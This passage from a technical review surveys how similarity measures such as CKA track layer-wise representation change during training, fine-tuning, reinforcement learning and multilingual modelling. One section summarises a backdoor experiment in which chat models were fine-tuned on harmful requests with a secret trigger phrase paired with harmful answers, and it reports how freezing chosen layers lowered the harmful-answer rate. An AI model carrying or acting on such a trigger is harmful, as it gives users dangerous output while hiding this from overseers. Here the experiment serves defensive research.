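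However, one study suggests that some properties of the top layer may be fixed before those of the middle layers. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked roughly how many dimensions each layer's representations occupied while Transformers learned eight tasks. The number fell temporarily before a model acquired a task, and it fell most in the top layers in all 32 combinations of task and model size. Afterward, the final layer stayed compressed while the middle layers expanded again. This measure doesn't show when a layer's full representation settles.

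In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) compared image models at every pair of selected points in training, so the comparison did not rely on the final checkpoint. They used linear CKA and, in their main experiments, a constant learning rate. The layers of a vision Transformer changed together, while those of a convolutional network with residual connections did not. Sharon and Dar attribute this to the strong influence of residual connections in the Transformer.

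They may have seen no bottom-up order partly because of where they recorded the activations. They recorded the outputs of whole Transformer blocks, which are states of the residual stream, while Diehl Martinez and colleagues recorded each step's contribution separately. The same Transformer could therefore show synchronized changes in its residual stream and a bottom-up order in the individual contributions.

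### Adding second seeds to Pythia

Diehl Martinez and colleagues did not compare their curves with those from a second seed. The original suite contained one run of each model because, according to *Pythia* (2023), training 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. Van der Wal and colleagues later added nine seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with all 154 checkpoints for each run, so the comparison is now possible for small models.

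Their results on multiple-choice questions show why such curves are useful. They measured agreement between models' answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between seeds stayed at about 0.5 from step 10,000 until the end of training, while each model's agreement with its own final answers continued to rise, so much of the later change in answers was specific to the run. Representations could follow a similar pattern, and comparing each checkpoint only with the final one would not show this.

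Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how much the directions used by their probing classifiers changed between checkpoints. The change peaked around step 2,000, when the learning rate was highest, and then declined roughly in line with it. Some of the apparent settling may therefore come from the training schedule.

One extra seed may not be enough for a baseline. Among the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model, two had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Using either as the only extra seed could make the baseline misleading.

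## Measuring what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so researchers can compare each layer with the same layer before fine-tuning. Both versions usually split text into the same tokens and have the same number of layers and neurons, which avoids most of the difficulties of comparing different models. The similarity score still depends on the text the models are run on, and researchers still need a baseline to interpret it.

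### Comparing a model before and after

1. Choose two sets of texts that the model did not see during fine-tuning: one from the task's own domain and one of general text, such as Wikipedia.
2. Run the pretrained and fine-tuned models on both sets, and record the activation matrices Xₗ and Yₗ at the same place in each layer l.
3. Compute s(Xₗ, Yₗ) for every layer and both sets of texts.
4. Fine-tune the pretrained model again with a different random seed, which changes the data order and the starting weights of any new output layer. Then compute s(Yₗ, Y′ₗ) between the two fine-tuned models.

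In-domain text shows how much the model's handling of the task has changed. General text shows how far the change extends beyond the task.

The second fine-tuning run helps separate the effect of the task from chance. Because CKA is a cosine similarity, the score expected by chance is easy to estimate. Suppose a layer in each fine-tuned model has a CKA of 0.6 with the same layer in the pretrained model. If the changes in the two runs had nothing in common, the fine-tuned layers would score about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. A score of 0.9 would mean that both runs changed the layer in much the same way, so the task is probably responsible.

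Researchers can also track changes during fine-tuning. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses linear CKA to compare the pretrained model with a checkpoint from each epoch.

### Three tasks, three depths of change

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT separately on three tasks:

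- natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 433,000 sentence pairs from a dataset called MNLI
- question answering, which means marking the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, with more than 100,000 questions from a dataset called SQuAD
- dependency parsing, which means working out which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically

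They measured the change with RSA, using cosine similarities between the representations of 5,000 randomly chosen tokens. To avoid relying on a single pretraining run, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy and averaged the results.

On Wikipedia sentences, fine-tuning hardly changed the lowest layers for any task, but the tasks differed in how far down the changes reached. MNLI had the smallest effect, with even the second-to-last layer having an RSA score of 0.84 with the pretrained model. The SQuAD model stayed similar to the pretrained model up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

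The representations of the MNLI and SQuAD models changed considerably more on text from their own tasks than on Wikipedia sentences. The trend was similar when Merchant and colleagues used only the first sentence of each MNLI sentence pair, so the input format doesn't seem to explain it. Memorization doesn't explain it either, because the scores hardly differed between training examples and new ones.

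Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on the task even when its representations of general text stay highly similar. The model with an RSA score of 0.84 learned to classify MNLI pairs with 83.3% accuracy.

A fine-tuned model can keep most of its linguistic information even when its representations have low similarity to the pretrained model's. Merchant and colleagues trained probing classifiers for eight linguistic properties, including parts of speech and the relations between entities. Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI or SQuAD lowered the classifiers' scores by at most 2.9 points, whereas the scores for an untrained BERT were 6 to 41 points below those for the pretrained one. The paper describes the drops as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was 0.7 points, but the largest drops were several times that. Fine-tuning therefore probably removed or obscured a little linguistic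 information.

### The same pattern in other models

In the study of ten models described earlier, Wu and colleagues also used linear CKA to compare BERT and XLNet before and after fine-tuning. The models were fine-tuned on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests: MNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing) and SST-2 (whether a sentence is positive or negative). The top layers changed most in both models, and attention heads followed the same pattern.

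Fine-tuning made XLNet more specialized to each task than BERT. In BERT, fine-tuning on SST-2 changed the top layers more than the other tasks did, perhaps because SST-2 is the only one of the four that uses single sentences instead of pairs. In XLNet, fine-tuning on any of the tasks made the top layers very different from all the layers of models fine-tuned on other tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on several tasks at once may therefore help XLNet less than BERT.

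*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to GPT-2 and T5, an encoder-decoder model. Later layers again changed most. GPT-2's last layers changed more than BERT's, but fewer of its layers changed. In T5's encoder, similarity to the pretrained model rose again between layers 11 and 12 on some datasets.

The exact scores are hard to interpret because Neerudu and colleagues used plain linear CKA on only 100 sentences, with one vector of 768 numbers per sentence. The formula given earlier predicts a score of about 0.88 for two unrelated layers of this size with evenly spread variance. Neerudu and colleagues also suspected that CKA overestimates similarity, because it was sometimes slightly higher than a second measure, similarity through inverted representations (STIR). STIR finds inputs that one model represents almost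 identically and checks whether the other model does too.

To see how the scores relate to performance, a classifier was trained on each layer's representations before and after fine-tuning. Layers with lower CKA had a larger gap in accuracy between the two versions. This is evidence that the changes matter for the tasks, but CKA and the accuracy gap both vary with depth, which could explain the association without a direct link between them.

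### Are unchanged layers unnecessary?

If the lower layers hardly change, it is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't need them. Freezing experiments test a weaker claim, which is that these layers don't need further training. Wu and colleagues froze either the bottom or the top six layers of each 12-layer model throughout fine-tuning:

| Model and frozen layers | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP |
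|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 92.4 | 84.1 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| BERT, bottom six | 93.0 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| BERT, top six | 92.0 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| XLNet, none | 93.9 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| XLNet, bottom six | 93.9 | 85.6 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| XLNet, top six | 93.1 | 84.8 | 87.9 | 90.8 |

Freezing the bottom half of the layers had almost no effect on scores for most tasks and more than halved the computation for backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to update the weights. But freezing the top half also lowered the average score by only about one point in each model. So although the top layers normally change most, the lower layers can largely learn the task without changes to the top ones.

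Merchant and colleagues froze BERT's layers from the bottom up during fine-tuning and found that the number of layers that had to change depended on the task, consistent with the RSA results. Performance on MNLI held up until the freezing reached the last two layers. Performance on SQuAD dropped when three or fewer layers could change, and performance on parsing dropped with even fewer layers frozen.

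A frozen layer still processes the text, and every layer above depends on its output, so researchers have to remove a layer to find out whether the model needs it. Merchant and colleagues removed layers from the top of BERT and fine-tuned the shortened models. On MNLI and SQuAD, models with at most six of the 12 layers performed nearly as well as the full model. The upper layers, which changed most when the full model was fine-tuned, were therefore largely dispensable for these tasks, and the lower layers did much of the processing these tasks required even though they barely changed.

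Similarity between layers of the same fine-tuned model is a better guide to which layers can be removed. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, computed CKA between all pairs of layers in models fine-tuned on twelve language-understanding tasks. They compared representations of the classifier token, a special token that the output layer uses to make its prediction. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, two variants of BERT, the early layers resembled one another, as did the late layers, but the two groups had little in common. ELECTRA, which is pretrained to detect replaced words, did not show this pattern.

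The late layers therefore seemed to add little. Phang and colleagues confirmed this by removing the top few layers of fine-tuned models, which did not hurt performance even without further training. In this case high CKA correctly predicted that behavior would stay much the same, but the comparison was between layers, not between the model before and after fine-tuning.

*CRaSh* (2023) reports a similar result for OPT-1.3B, which predicts the next word. Removing layers from a cluster of similar ones changed the model's predictions less than removing layers at regular intervals.

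In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that change and importance differ. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets for sentiment, translation and question answering. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the correct output by calculating how the output would change if that connection carried activations from a corrupted input. The 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of performance, and disrupting the selected connections did much more damage than disrupting the same number of random ones.

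Layer-by-layer CKA showed that the late layers changed most, but most of the important components were in other layers. A layer can matter for a task because pretraining already made it useful, in which case it needs little change during fine-tuning.

### Does backpropagation explain why top layers change most?

A reviewer of the paper by Wu and colleagues objected that larger changes in the upper layers look like a natural consequence of backpropagation, and Wu and colleagues agreed. Backpropagation sends signals from the output layer down, and these can shrink on the way. The lower layers would then change little whatever the task. Merchant and colleagues raised the same possibility.

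Changes also accumulate with depth, as they do during pretraining. If every layer multiplied the similarity to the pretrained model by 0.98, layer 1 would score 0.98 and layer 12 would score 0.78, even though every layer had changed equally.

These effects probably explain part of the pattern, but not all of it. Merchant and colleagues used the same model for all three tasks, yet parsing changed much lower layers than MNLI did. In the freezing experiments, BERT and XLNet still did well when only their bottom halves could change, which shows that the training signal reaches the lower layers strongly enough for them to learn. Wu and colleagues add that in related work, XLNet's middle layers brought larger gains in fine-tuning.

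One control is to add random noise to the pretrained weights, matched in size to the fine-tuning changes in each layer, and compute the same similarity curve. If noise produces the same curve as fine-tuning, we can learn little about the task from the curve's shape. Another control is to restore the pretrained weights a few layers at a time and measure how much worse the fine-tuned model becomes.

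### Layers that matter before fine-tuning begins

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) used this second approach in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned five chat and instruction models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on five datasets. For each layer, they restored the original weights of that layer and its neighbors and measured the model's loss on test data. A large loss meant that fine-tuning had made important changes in those layers.

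They then tried to predict these layers from the model as it was before fine-tuning. For each layer l, they averaged its linear CKA with the k layers on either side:

δₗ = (1/2k) Σⱼ CKA(Xₗ, Xₗ₊ⱼ)

The sum runs from j = −k to k, leaving out 0. If k = 1 and layer 12 has a CKA of 0.90 with layer 11 and 0.94 with layer 13, then δ is 0.92. A low δ means the representation changes quickly from one layer to the next. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the representation changed quickly between layers 8 and 14 and changed little after layer 15.

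Restoring the old weights usually led to the highest loss in layers with a low δ. The rank correlation between δ and the resulting loss was between −0.84 and −0.88 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and between −0.51 and −0.97 across the other four models. For the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no chat training, it was between −0.31 and 0.15. So δ seems to predict the loss only for models that have already had some fine-tuning.

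These correlations may look stronger than they are. Neighboring layers share most of the layers used to calculate δ and the loss, so both values change smoothly with depth, and two smooth curves can easily correlate. Liu and colleagues got more convincing evidence from experiments in which they chose layers by δ and then trained or froze them. Training only the five layers with the lowest δ in Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the loss faster than training the five with the highest, and came close to training the whole model.

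They also tested a behavior that fine-tuning should not produce. They trained models on 107 harmful requests. Half included a secret trigger phrase and were paired with harmful answers, and the rest were paired with safe answers. The table gives the percentage of the trained models' answers that GPT-4 rated as maximally harmful.

| Frozen layers | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Phi-3-mini |
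|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 22.0% | 74.3% |
| Five with the highest δ | 17.7% | 12.7% | 51.7% |
| Five with the lowest δ | 9.0% | 2.2% | 42.7% |

Freezing the layers with the lowest δ worked best in all three models. But freezing the other five also roughly halved the rate in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so a layer with a high δ may still contribute to a change in behavior.

These results also qualify the idea that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers of a model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the most important weight changes were around the middle layers. The activations of later layers can still differ more from those of the original model, because they carry those changes forward.

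### Instruction tuning on more than 60 tasks

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks at once, each phrased as a request. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer* (not the 2025 paper of the same name), studied its effects on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. They used Flan, a collection of more than 60 datasets covering twelve types of task, such as translation and sentiment analysis.

One study trained a separate specialist model for each task, in addition to the instruction-tuned model. It used linear CKA to compare the specialists' representations of the last token of each instruction with those of the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. If the pretrained model's representations already resemble a specialist's, training on that task has changed them little.

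The pretrained model was similar to the specialists for sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning. It was much less similar for translation, summarization and turning structured data into text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pretraining already encodes the first group of tasks well but not the second.

They divide the instruction-tuned model into three groups of layers:

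- **Layers 1 to 9:** For many tasks, the instruction-tuned model was less similar to the specialists than the pretrained model was. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more general features shared across tasks.
- **Layers 10 to 15:** Similarity to the specialists rose sharply for all tasks. The representations also began to need more principal components than the pretrained model's to reach 99% of the variance.
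- **Layers 16 to 32:** Similarity to the specialists stayed fairly high, as the model continued to refine its task-specific representations.

The evidence doesn't establish the first interpretation, that the early layers are more general. Their lower similarity to specialists could also mean that training on many tasks for up to 100,000 steps changed them more than training on a single task for up to 10,000 steps did. High similarity in the later layers is ambiguous too. Two models that have learned the same answer format may have similar representations at the last token of an instruction, just before the answer, even if one gives better answers. The further checks, which plotted how tasks cluster and counted principal components, examined only representations, so they don't show whether models with high CKA give equally good answers.

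The datasets differed in size, which could have affected plain CKA. Zhao and colleagues found no clear relationship between dataset size and CKA, although the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.46 across layers.

On seven tasks left out of instruction tuning, the middle group of layers was no longer recognizable. Up to layer 12, the pretrained model was slightly more similar to the specialists for several tasks, while the instruction-tuned model became more similar in higher layers. The division into three groups therefore describes tasks the model was trained on. It also comes from a single model, which Zhao and colleagues trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might change the layers differently.

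### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with mathematics, science questions and tool use as new tasks.

One study measured how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning each changed a model in general. It compared each fine-tuned model with the original on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks, using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are near neighbors. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both models had reached similar accuracy on the new task.

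The models' behavior differed in line with their similarity scores. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. Reinforcement learning left these results almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on the new task but weakened older abilities. Even the model that scored 0.94 behaved differently than before, since it had learned a new task.

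A low similarity score also doesn't reliably show how much a model has forgotten. In a small network trained to classify images, Shenfeld and colleagues compared several possible predictors of forgetting. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original ones. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas changes in activations explained 52% to 55%. But they measured those changes as plain distances between old and new activations, which increase even when a layer merely rotates, so the experiment doesn't show how well CKA would have predicted forgetting.

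Supervised training may be able to limit forgetting as much as reinforcement learning does. In the small network, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. How much a model forgets seems to depend on how close the training answers are to those it would already give.

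Two papers from 2026 support the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, using methods other than CKA. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined which of the original model's attention heads remained in the circuit, the group of components behind its behavior. After reinforcement learning, retained heads outnumbered lost ones in most of the 36 layers. The study used the same model and collection of science questions as Shenfeld and colleagues, so it provides little evidence about other models. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves mathematically that the two methods differ in how much a model retains. It also discusses two supervised models that forgot different amounts after training on different but equally correct labels, which fits the idea that the choice of answers matters.

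*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tested behavior more broadly, measuring the alignment of four models, or how well they keep to intended standards of behavior, before and after training on two kinds of tasks. Supervised fine-tuning changed the alignment measures substantially more than reinforcement learning did, and some measures changed much more than others. A single similarity score per layer could not show which behaviors had changed.

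*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that high CKA doesn't rule out a large change in behavior. The models studied had 3 to 24 billion parameters and went through mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on about 27 billion tokens that included mathematics, code and science. They then went through reinforcement learning. CKA between the versions before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 in three models and on three kinds of text. Yet when mid-training had included science, reinforcement learning raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, by 17 to 28 points.

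Runwal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of the weights, and that these changes were much the same with or without prior mid-training. But reinforcement learning was far less effective without mid-training, and most of the base models still scored near zero on competition mathematics. Rounding may partly explain why so few weights changed. Shenfeld and colleagues saw similarly sparse changes when they stored weights in a low-precision format but not at higher precision, although the models performed equally well in both cases.

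Two models with a CKA of 0.998 can differ more than that number suggests. Since CKA is a cosine, the part of the new similarity table that doesn't match the old one can still be about 6% as long as the whole table, and linear CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions. Small differences can also add up when a model writes a solution of a thousand tokens, because each token affects the ones that follow. CKA on a fixed text misses this because both models read the same words, whatever they would have written themselves. Comparing the two versions on solutions written by the newer one, and checking how often they would choose a different next token, would show whether the change is concentrated at a few decisive tokens.

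## Comparing languages inside multilingual models

Researchers can also use similarity measures to find out whether one model represents different languages in similar ways. They run the model on a set of sentences and their translations, then compare the two activation matrices for each layer. Row i of X might come from an English sentence and row i of Y from its French translation. Unlike most of the earlier comparisons, which vary the model or layer, this one varies only the text.

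The columns of the two matrices therefore represent the same neurons, unlike in separately trained models. SVCCA and CKA ignore this correspondence, which later became the main objection to using them to compare languages.

### One row per sentence

Tokens in a sentence and its translation don't line up. The second word is "white" in "the white house" but "maison" (house) in "la maison blanche", and many translations differ in length. Researchers therefore usually average a sentence's token vectors to get one row per sentence. *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) points out that this treats every token in one sentence as equally likely to match every token in the other.

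Averaging discards word order and the link between each word and its vector, so two languages can score highly even if the model represents individual words differently. It also keeps similarities that have little to do with meaning, because translations often share names, numbers and punctuation.

As a check, Kudugunta and colleagues treated each token as a separate row. The languages then formed less distinct clusters, and the trend across layers was similar except at the top of the encoder. But the rows no longer matched in meaning, so this check provides little evidence about what averaging loses.

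### Language families in a translation model

Kudugunta and colleagues trained a Transformer with 375 million parameters, six encoder layers and six decoder layers to translate between English and 102 other languages. The training data ranged from about 10,000 sentence pairs for some languages to a billion for others. They then used SVCCA, with a 99% variance cutoff, to compare all 103 languages on nearly 3,000 sentences translated into every language.

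The languages clustered by family, and often by branches within a family. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbors even though the Serbian text was in Cyrillic script and the Croatian text in Roman script, so they had no vocabulary in common. Script had some influence on the embeddings, but it faded toward the top of the encoder, as the three nearest neighbors of some languages show:

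| Language | Nearest in the embeddings | Nearest at the top of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Catalan, Galician, Portuguese | Catalan, Portuguese, Galician |
| Urdu | Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto | Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali |
| Yiddish | Lao, German, Thai | German, Norwegian, Danish |
| Basque | Indonesian, Javanese, Portuguese | Portuguese, Spanish, Galician |

Basque has no known relatives, and at the top of the encoder its representations are most similar to those of languages spoken nearby. This similarity could come from borrowed words or from the training data, because web pages from neighboring regions often cover the same subjects.

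The ranking of languages is more informative than the size of the scores, which may be inflated because 3,000 sentences is a small sample for layers that probably have 1,024 neurons.

### The effect of the target language

In this model, a tag at the start of each source sentence specifies the language to translate into. When the target was English, the representations of the source languages became more similar toward the top of the encoder but were still far from perfectly aligned. When the source was English, the representations of the same sentences for different target languages became less similar. Researchers comparing languages therefore have to state which target they used.

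Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024), in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*, examined this effect with a new baseline. They gave translation models sentences tagged for translation into their own language, such as English into English. The models had not trained on such pairs but could usually reproduce the input. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, one model scored 73.5 for English to English and 44.0 for German to English.

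Using SVCCA, they compared the baseline for one language with three other cases. If the baseline is English tagged for English, these are:

- German sentences tagged for English, which differ only in the source language
- the same English sentences tagged for German, which differ only in the target language
- German sentences tagged for German, which differ in both

Similarity in the first case rose steadily through the encoder, and by layers 5 and 6 the target language had the largest influence. At some layers, changing only the tag lowered similarity as much as changing both the tag and the source language. Models with eight and ten encoder layers showed the same pattern. The baseline is less reliable for some languages, such as Turkish, where translating Turkish to Turkish had a BLEU score of only 36.6.

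Other researchers had plotted encoder outputs in two dimensions and concluded that the encoder makes sentences language-neutral. Qu and colleagues found that tokens with the same meaning do cluster together across source languages, but within the target language's region of activation space, so both descriptions can be correct.

Separating the source text from the translation also matters in newer models. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares language models that were each fine-tuned to translate English into a different Indian language. In the last layer, CKA between these models was often above 0.95 for the English source text but sometimes below 0.20 for the translations. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the English text was the same for every model while the translations were in different languages.

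### The dispute over multilingual BERT

Multilingual BERT is a 12-layer model that learned to fill in masked words in Wikipedia text from more than 100 languages, without sentences paired with their translations. Even so, researchers can fine-tune it on a task in English and use it for the same task in other languages, which they call zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. One possible explanation is that the model has an interlingua, a common representation for sentences with the same meaning in any language.

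Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, argued against this. They used PWCCA on 15,000 examples in up to 28 languages from XNLI, a translated version of the inference task in MNLI. They compared the vectors of the classifier token at the start of each example instead of averaging over tokens. Similarity between languages fell with depth until the last layer, both before and after fine-tuning. A tree built from the scores at layer 6 closely resembled linguists' family tree of the languages. They concluded that the model separates languages instead of merging them.

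Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, reached a more favorable conclusion about shared representations. Instead of studying multilingual BERT, they trained their own eight-layer models, some on one language and some on two, and applied linear CKA to averaged token vectors from XNLI sentences. They used English paraphrases for comparison and encoders with random weights as a baseline. Both kinds of trained model showed cross-lingual similarity above that baseline, and it was highest in the first few layers. They therefore disagree with Singh and colleagues mainly about how much the languages share, and agree that similarity falls toward the top layers.

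The clearest contradiction came from *First Align, then Predict* (Muller, Elazar and colleagues, 2021), which applied plain linear CKA to averaged token vectors from multilingual BERT, using 1,000 translated sentences. Similarity between English and Russian rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 and then fell, and other languages followed the same trend. The chance score for plain CKA could be as high as 0.43 here. The peak is well above that, but this bias can differ between layers and could account for part of the rise and fall.

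An experiment that doesn't use CKA supports their interpretation. Muller and colleagues reset two layers at a time to random weights and then fine-tuned the model to parse English. Resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered the parsing score by only 1.0 point in English but by an average of 15.8 points in other languages. Resetting layers 11 and 12 hardly affected the English score and slightly improved scores in the other languages. The pretrained lower layers thus seem necessary for transfer between languages, while the upper layers can learn the task from scratch.

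### Measure, pooling or data?

Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, investigated why the papers disagreed. They ran multilingual BERT on 10,000 XNLI examples for each of five language pairs, which paired English with Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French. They tried every combination of three measures and two ways of representing a sentence on the same data, using 20 components for SVCCA. The table shows how similarity between languages changed from the lower layers to the deeper ones.

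| Sentence vector | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier token | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Average of all tokens | Rises slightly | Rises | Rises |

Similarity fell only when PWCCA was used with the classifier token. Changing either one reversed the trend, so the different datasets are not needed to explain the contradiction.

The classifier token summarized sentences poorly in most layers. In the first five, its vectors pointed in nearly the same direction for any two sentences, whether or not they were translations. Del and Fishel also searched 10,000 sentences for the translation of each English sentence by choosing the vector with the highest cosine similarity. With the classifier token, accuracy was almost zero in the first five layers. Even in later layers, it was about 30 percentage points lower than with averaged tokens. BERT's pretraining uses the classifier token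 only at the last layer, to predict whether one sentence follows another, so nothing directly trains it to summarize a sentence in earlier layers.

The high PWCCA scores in the early layers are hard to interpret as evidence of shared meaning. The vectors there varied little between sentences, and those small differences could correlate across languages for superficial reasons, such as sentence length.

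The family tree, however, doesn't depend on PWCCA. Del and Fishel used CKA on averaged token representations to compare all 378 pairs of 28 languages in multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a similar model. Estonian again grouped with Finnish, and Latvian with Lithuanian. Most languages were highly similar in the middle layers, but a few, including Urdu and Swahili, were much less so. A model can therefore align most languages and still represent related ones more similarly, so a family tree is not evidence against a shared representation.

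### What zero-shot transfer needs

A year later, *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, by the same two researchers, argued that even CKA with averaged tokens is a poor choice for this purpose. The argument starts from how zero-shot transfer works. Fine-tuning on English gives the output layer a weight for each neuron. Those weights will work for French only if the same neurons respond similarly to French sentences.

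CCA and CKA don't measure this. Suppose that network A from the first example holds a model's representations of four English words, and network B, the rotated copy, holds its representations of their French translations. CCA and CKA both give a score of 1. But suppose a classifier learned from the English words to answer "yes" when neuron 2 is positive. It would answer "yes" for cat and bridge in English, but for cat and dog in French, so it would misclassify two of the four French words.

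Del and Fishel proposed average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), which compares each neuron only with itself:

ANC(X, Y) = (1/p) Σⱼ |corr(xⱼ, yⱼ)|

Here xⱼ and yⱼ are the activations of neuron j for the sentences in each language, and p is the number of neurons. For networks A and B, the two correlations are 0.83 and 0.35, so ANC is 0.59. Because it relies on matching neurons, ANC cannot compare separately trained models.

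Their case study shows the opposite failure, where CKA is low even though transfer works. They trained three versions of XLM-R from scratch on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differed only in where they normalized activations. After fine-tuning on English XNLI, all three transferred about equally well, with an accuracy of 0.72 in French and 0.70 to 0.72 in Bulgarian. But CKA between languages dropped to about zero from layer 6 onward in Normformer, the version with the most normalization steps. A second training run from different starting weights gave the same result.

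The languages still had a lot in common in those layers. Searching 10,000 sentences by cosine similarity found the right French translation more than half the time. SVCCA and PWCCA were between 0.5 and 0.8, and ANC showed the same rise and fall as in the other two versions. Del and Fishel suspected that CKA's weighting by variance or its normalization caused the disagreement. The weighting could cause it if the languages matched mainly in low-variance neurons, which linear CKA almost ignores but ANC counts fully.

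ANC doesn't fully capture what transfer requires either. It uses absolute values because a later layer could reverse a neuron's sign, but an output layer trained only on English can't learn to do so for French. Correlation also ignores differences in a neuron's average activation between languages, even though these differences could shift every French prediction. And ANC counts all neurons equally, including any that the task doesn't use.

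Del and Fishel used ANC and found that similarity to English rose and then fell in larger masked models, with up to 10.7 billion parameters, and in next-word models with up to 7.5 billion. The pattern Muller and colleagues described is therefore not specific to multilingual BERT or to masked-word training.

### High similarity without a shared model

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses CKA to compare separately trained models, each trained on a single language. Across 36 language pairs, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78 when the sentences were translations of each other and 0.17 when they were shuffled. Scores were higher for related languages and for models that were better at predicting text.

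These models have no neurons in common, so an output layer trained on one would not work on another without some conversion. Wu, Conneau and colleagues showed in 2019 that a rotation can do this. They used translated sentences to fit a rotation between single-language BERT models, and could then use it to find translations. Across layers, the correlation between accuracy on this task and CKA was above 0.9 for each of the four language pairs. A high CKA may therefore indicate that two languages are easy to align, but not that a model has already aligned them.

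### Does similarity predict transfer?

Muller and colleagues found that CKA scores between languages correlated with how well transfer worked in multilingual BERT. Across 17 languages, the rank correlation was about 0.75 for parsing and part-of-speech tagging, and 0.47 for named-entity recognition. Researchers later examined whether this also holds for large language models.

*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of scoring a language's similarity to English, using 44 languages and six models with 12 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families. The scores included ANC but not CKA. On reading comprehension, the most predictive score for each model had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.97 with accuracy across languages, and in four of the six models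 that score was a version of ANC.

Picking the best of 27 scores inflates these correlations. The amount of training data could also explain much of the relationship, since a model trained on more text in a language is likely to align that language better with English and to answer questions in it more accurately.

Al Ali and colleagues found that similarity to English predicted translation quality as well as or better than similarity between the source and target languages. They see this as evidence that the models use English as an intermediate step. The two kinds of similarity are hard to separate, because a language that is close to English in a model is usually close to other languages too.

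*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to compare languages in six models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four solved examples in one language, followed by a problem in another. The tests covered seven tasks and up to 18 languages. Performance correlated more strongly with CKA between the two languages in the last layer than with their linguistic similarity, although the strength of the correlation varied by task and model.

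CKA is symmetric, meaning it gives a pair of languages the same score in either order, so it can't explain one of the study's main results. English, Spanish and German were among the best languages for the problem but among the worst for the examples, and Thai, Telugu and Bengali showed the reverse. Across languages, average results in the two roles had a correlation of −0.93.

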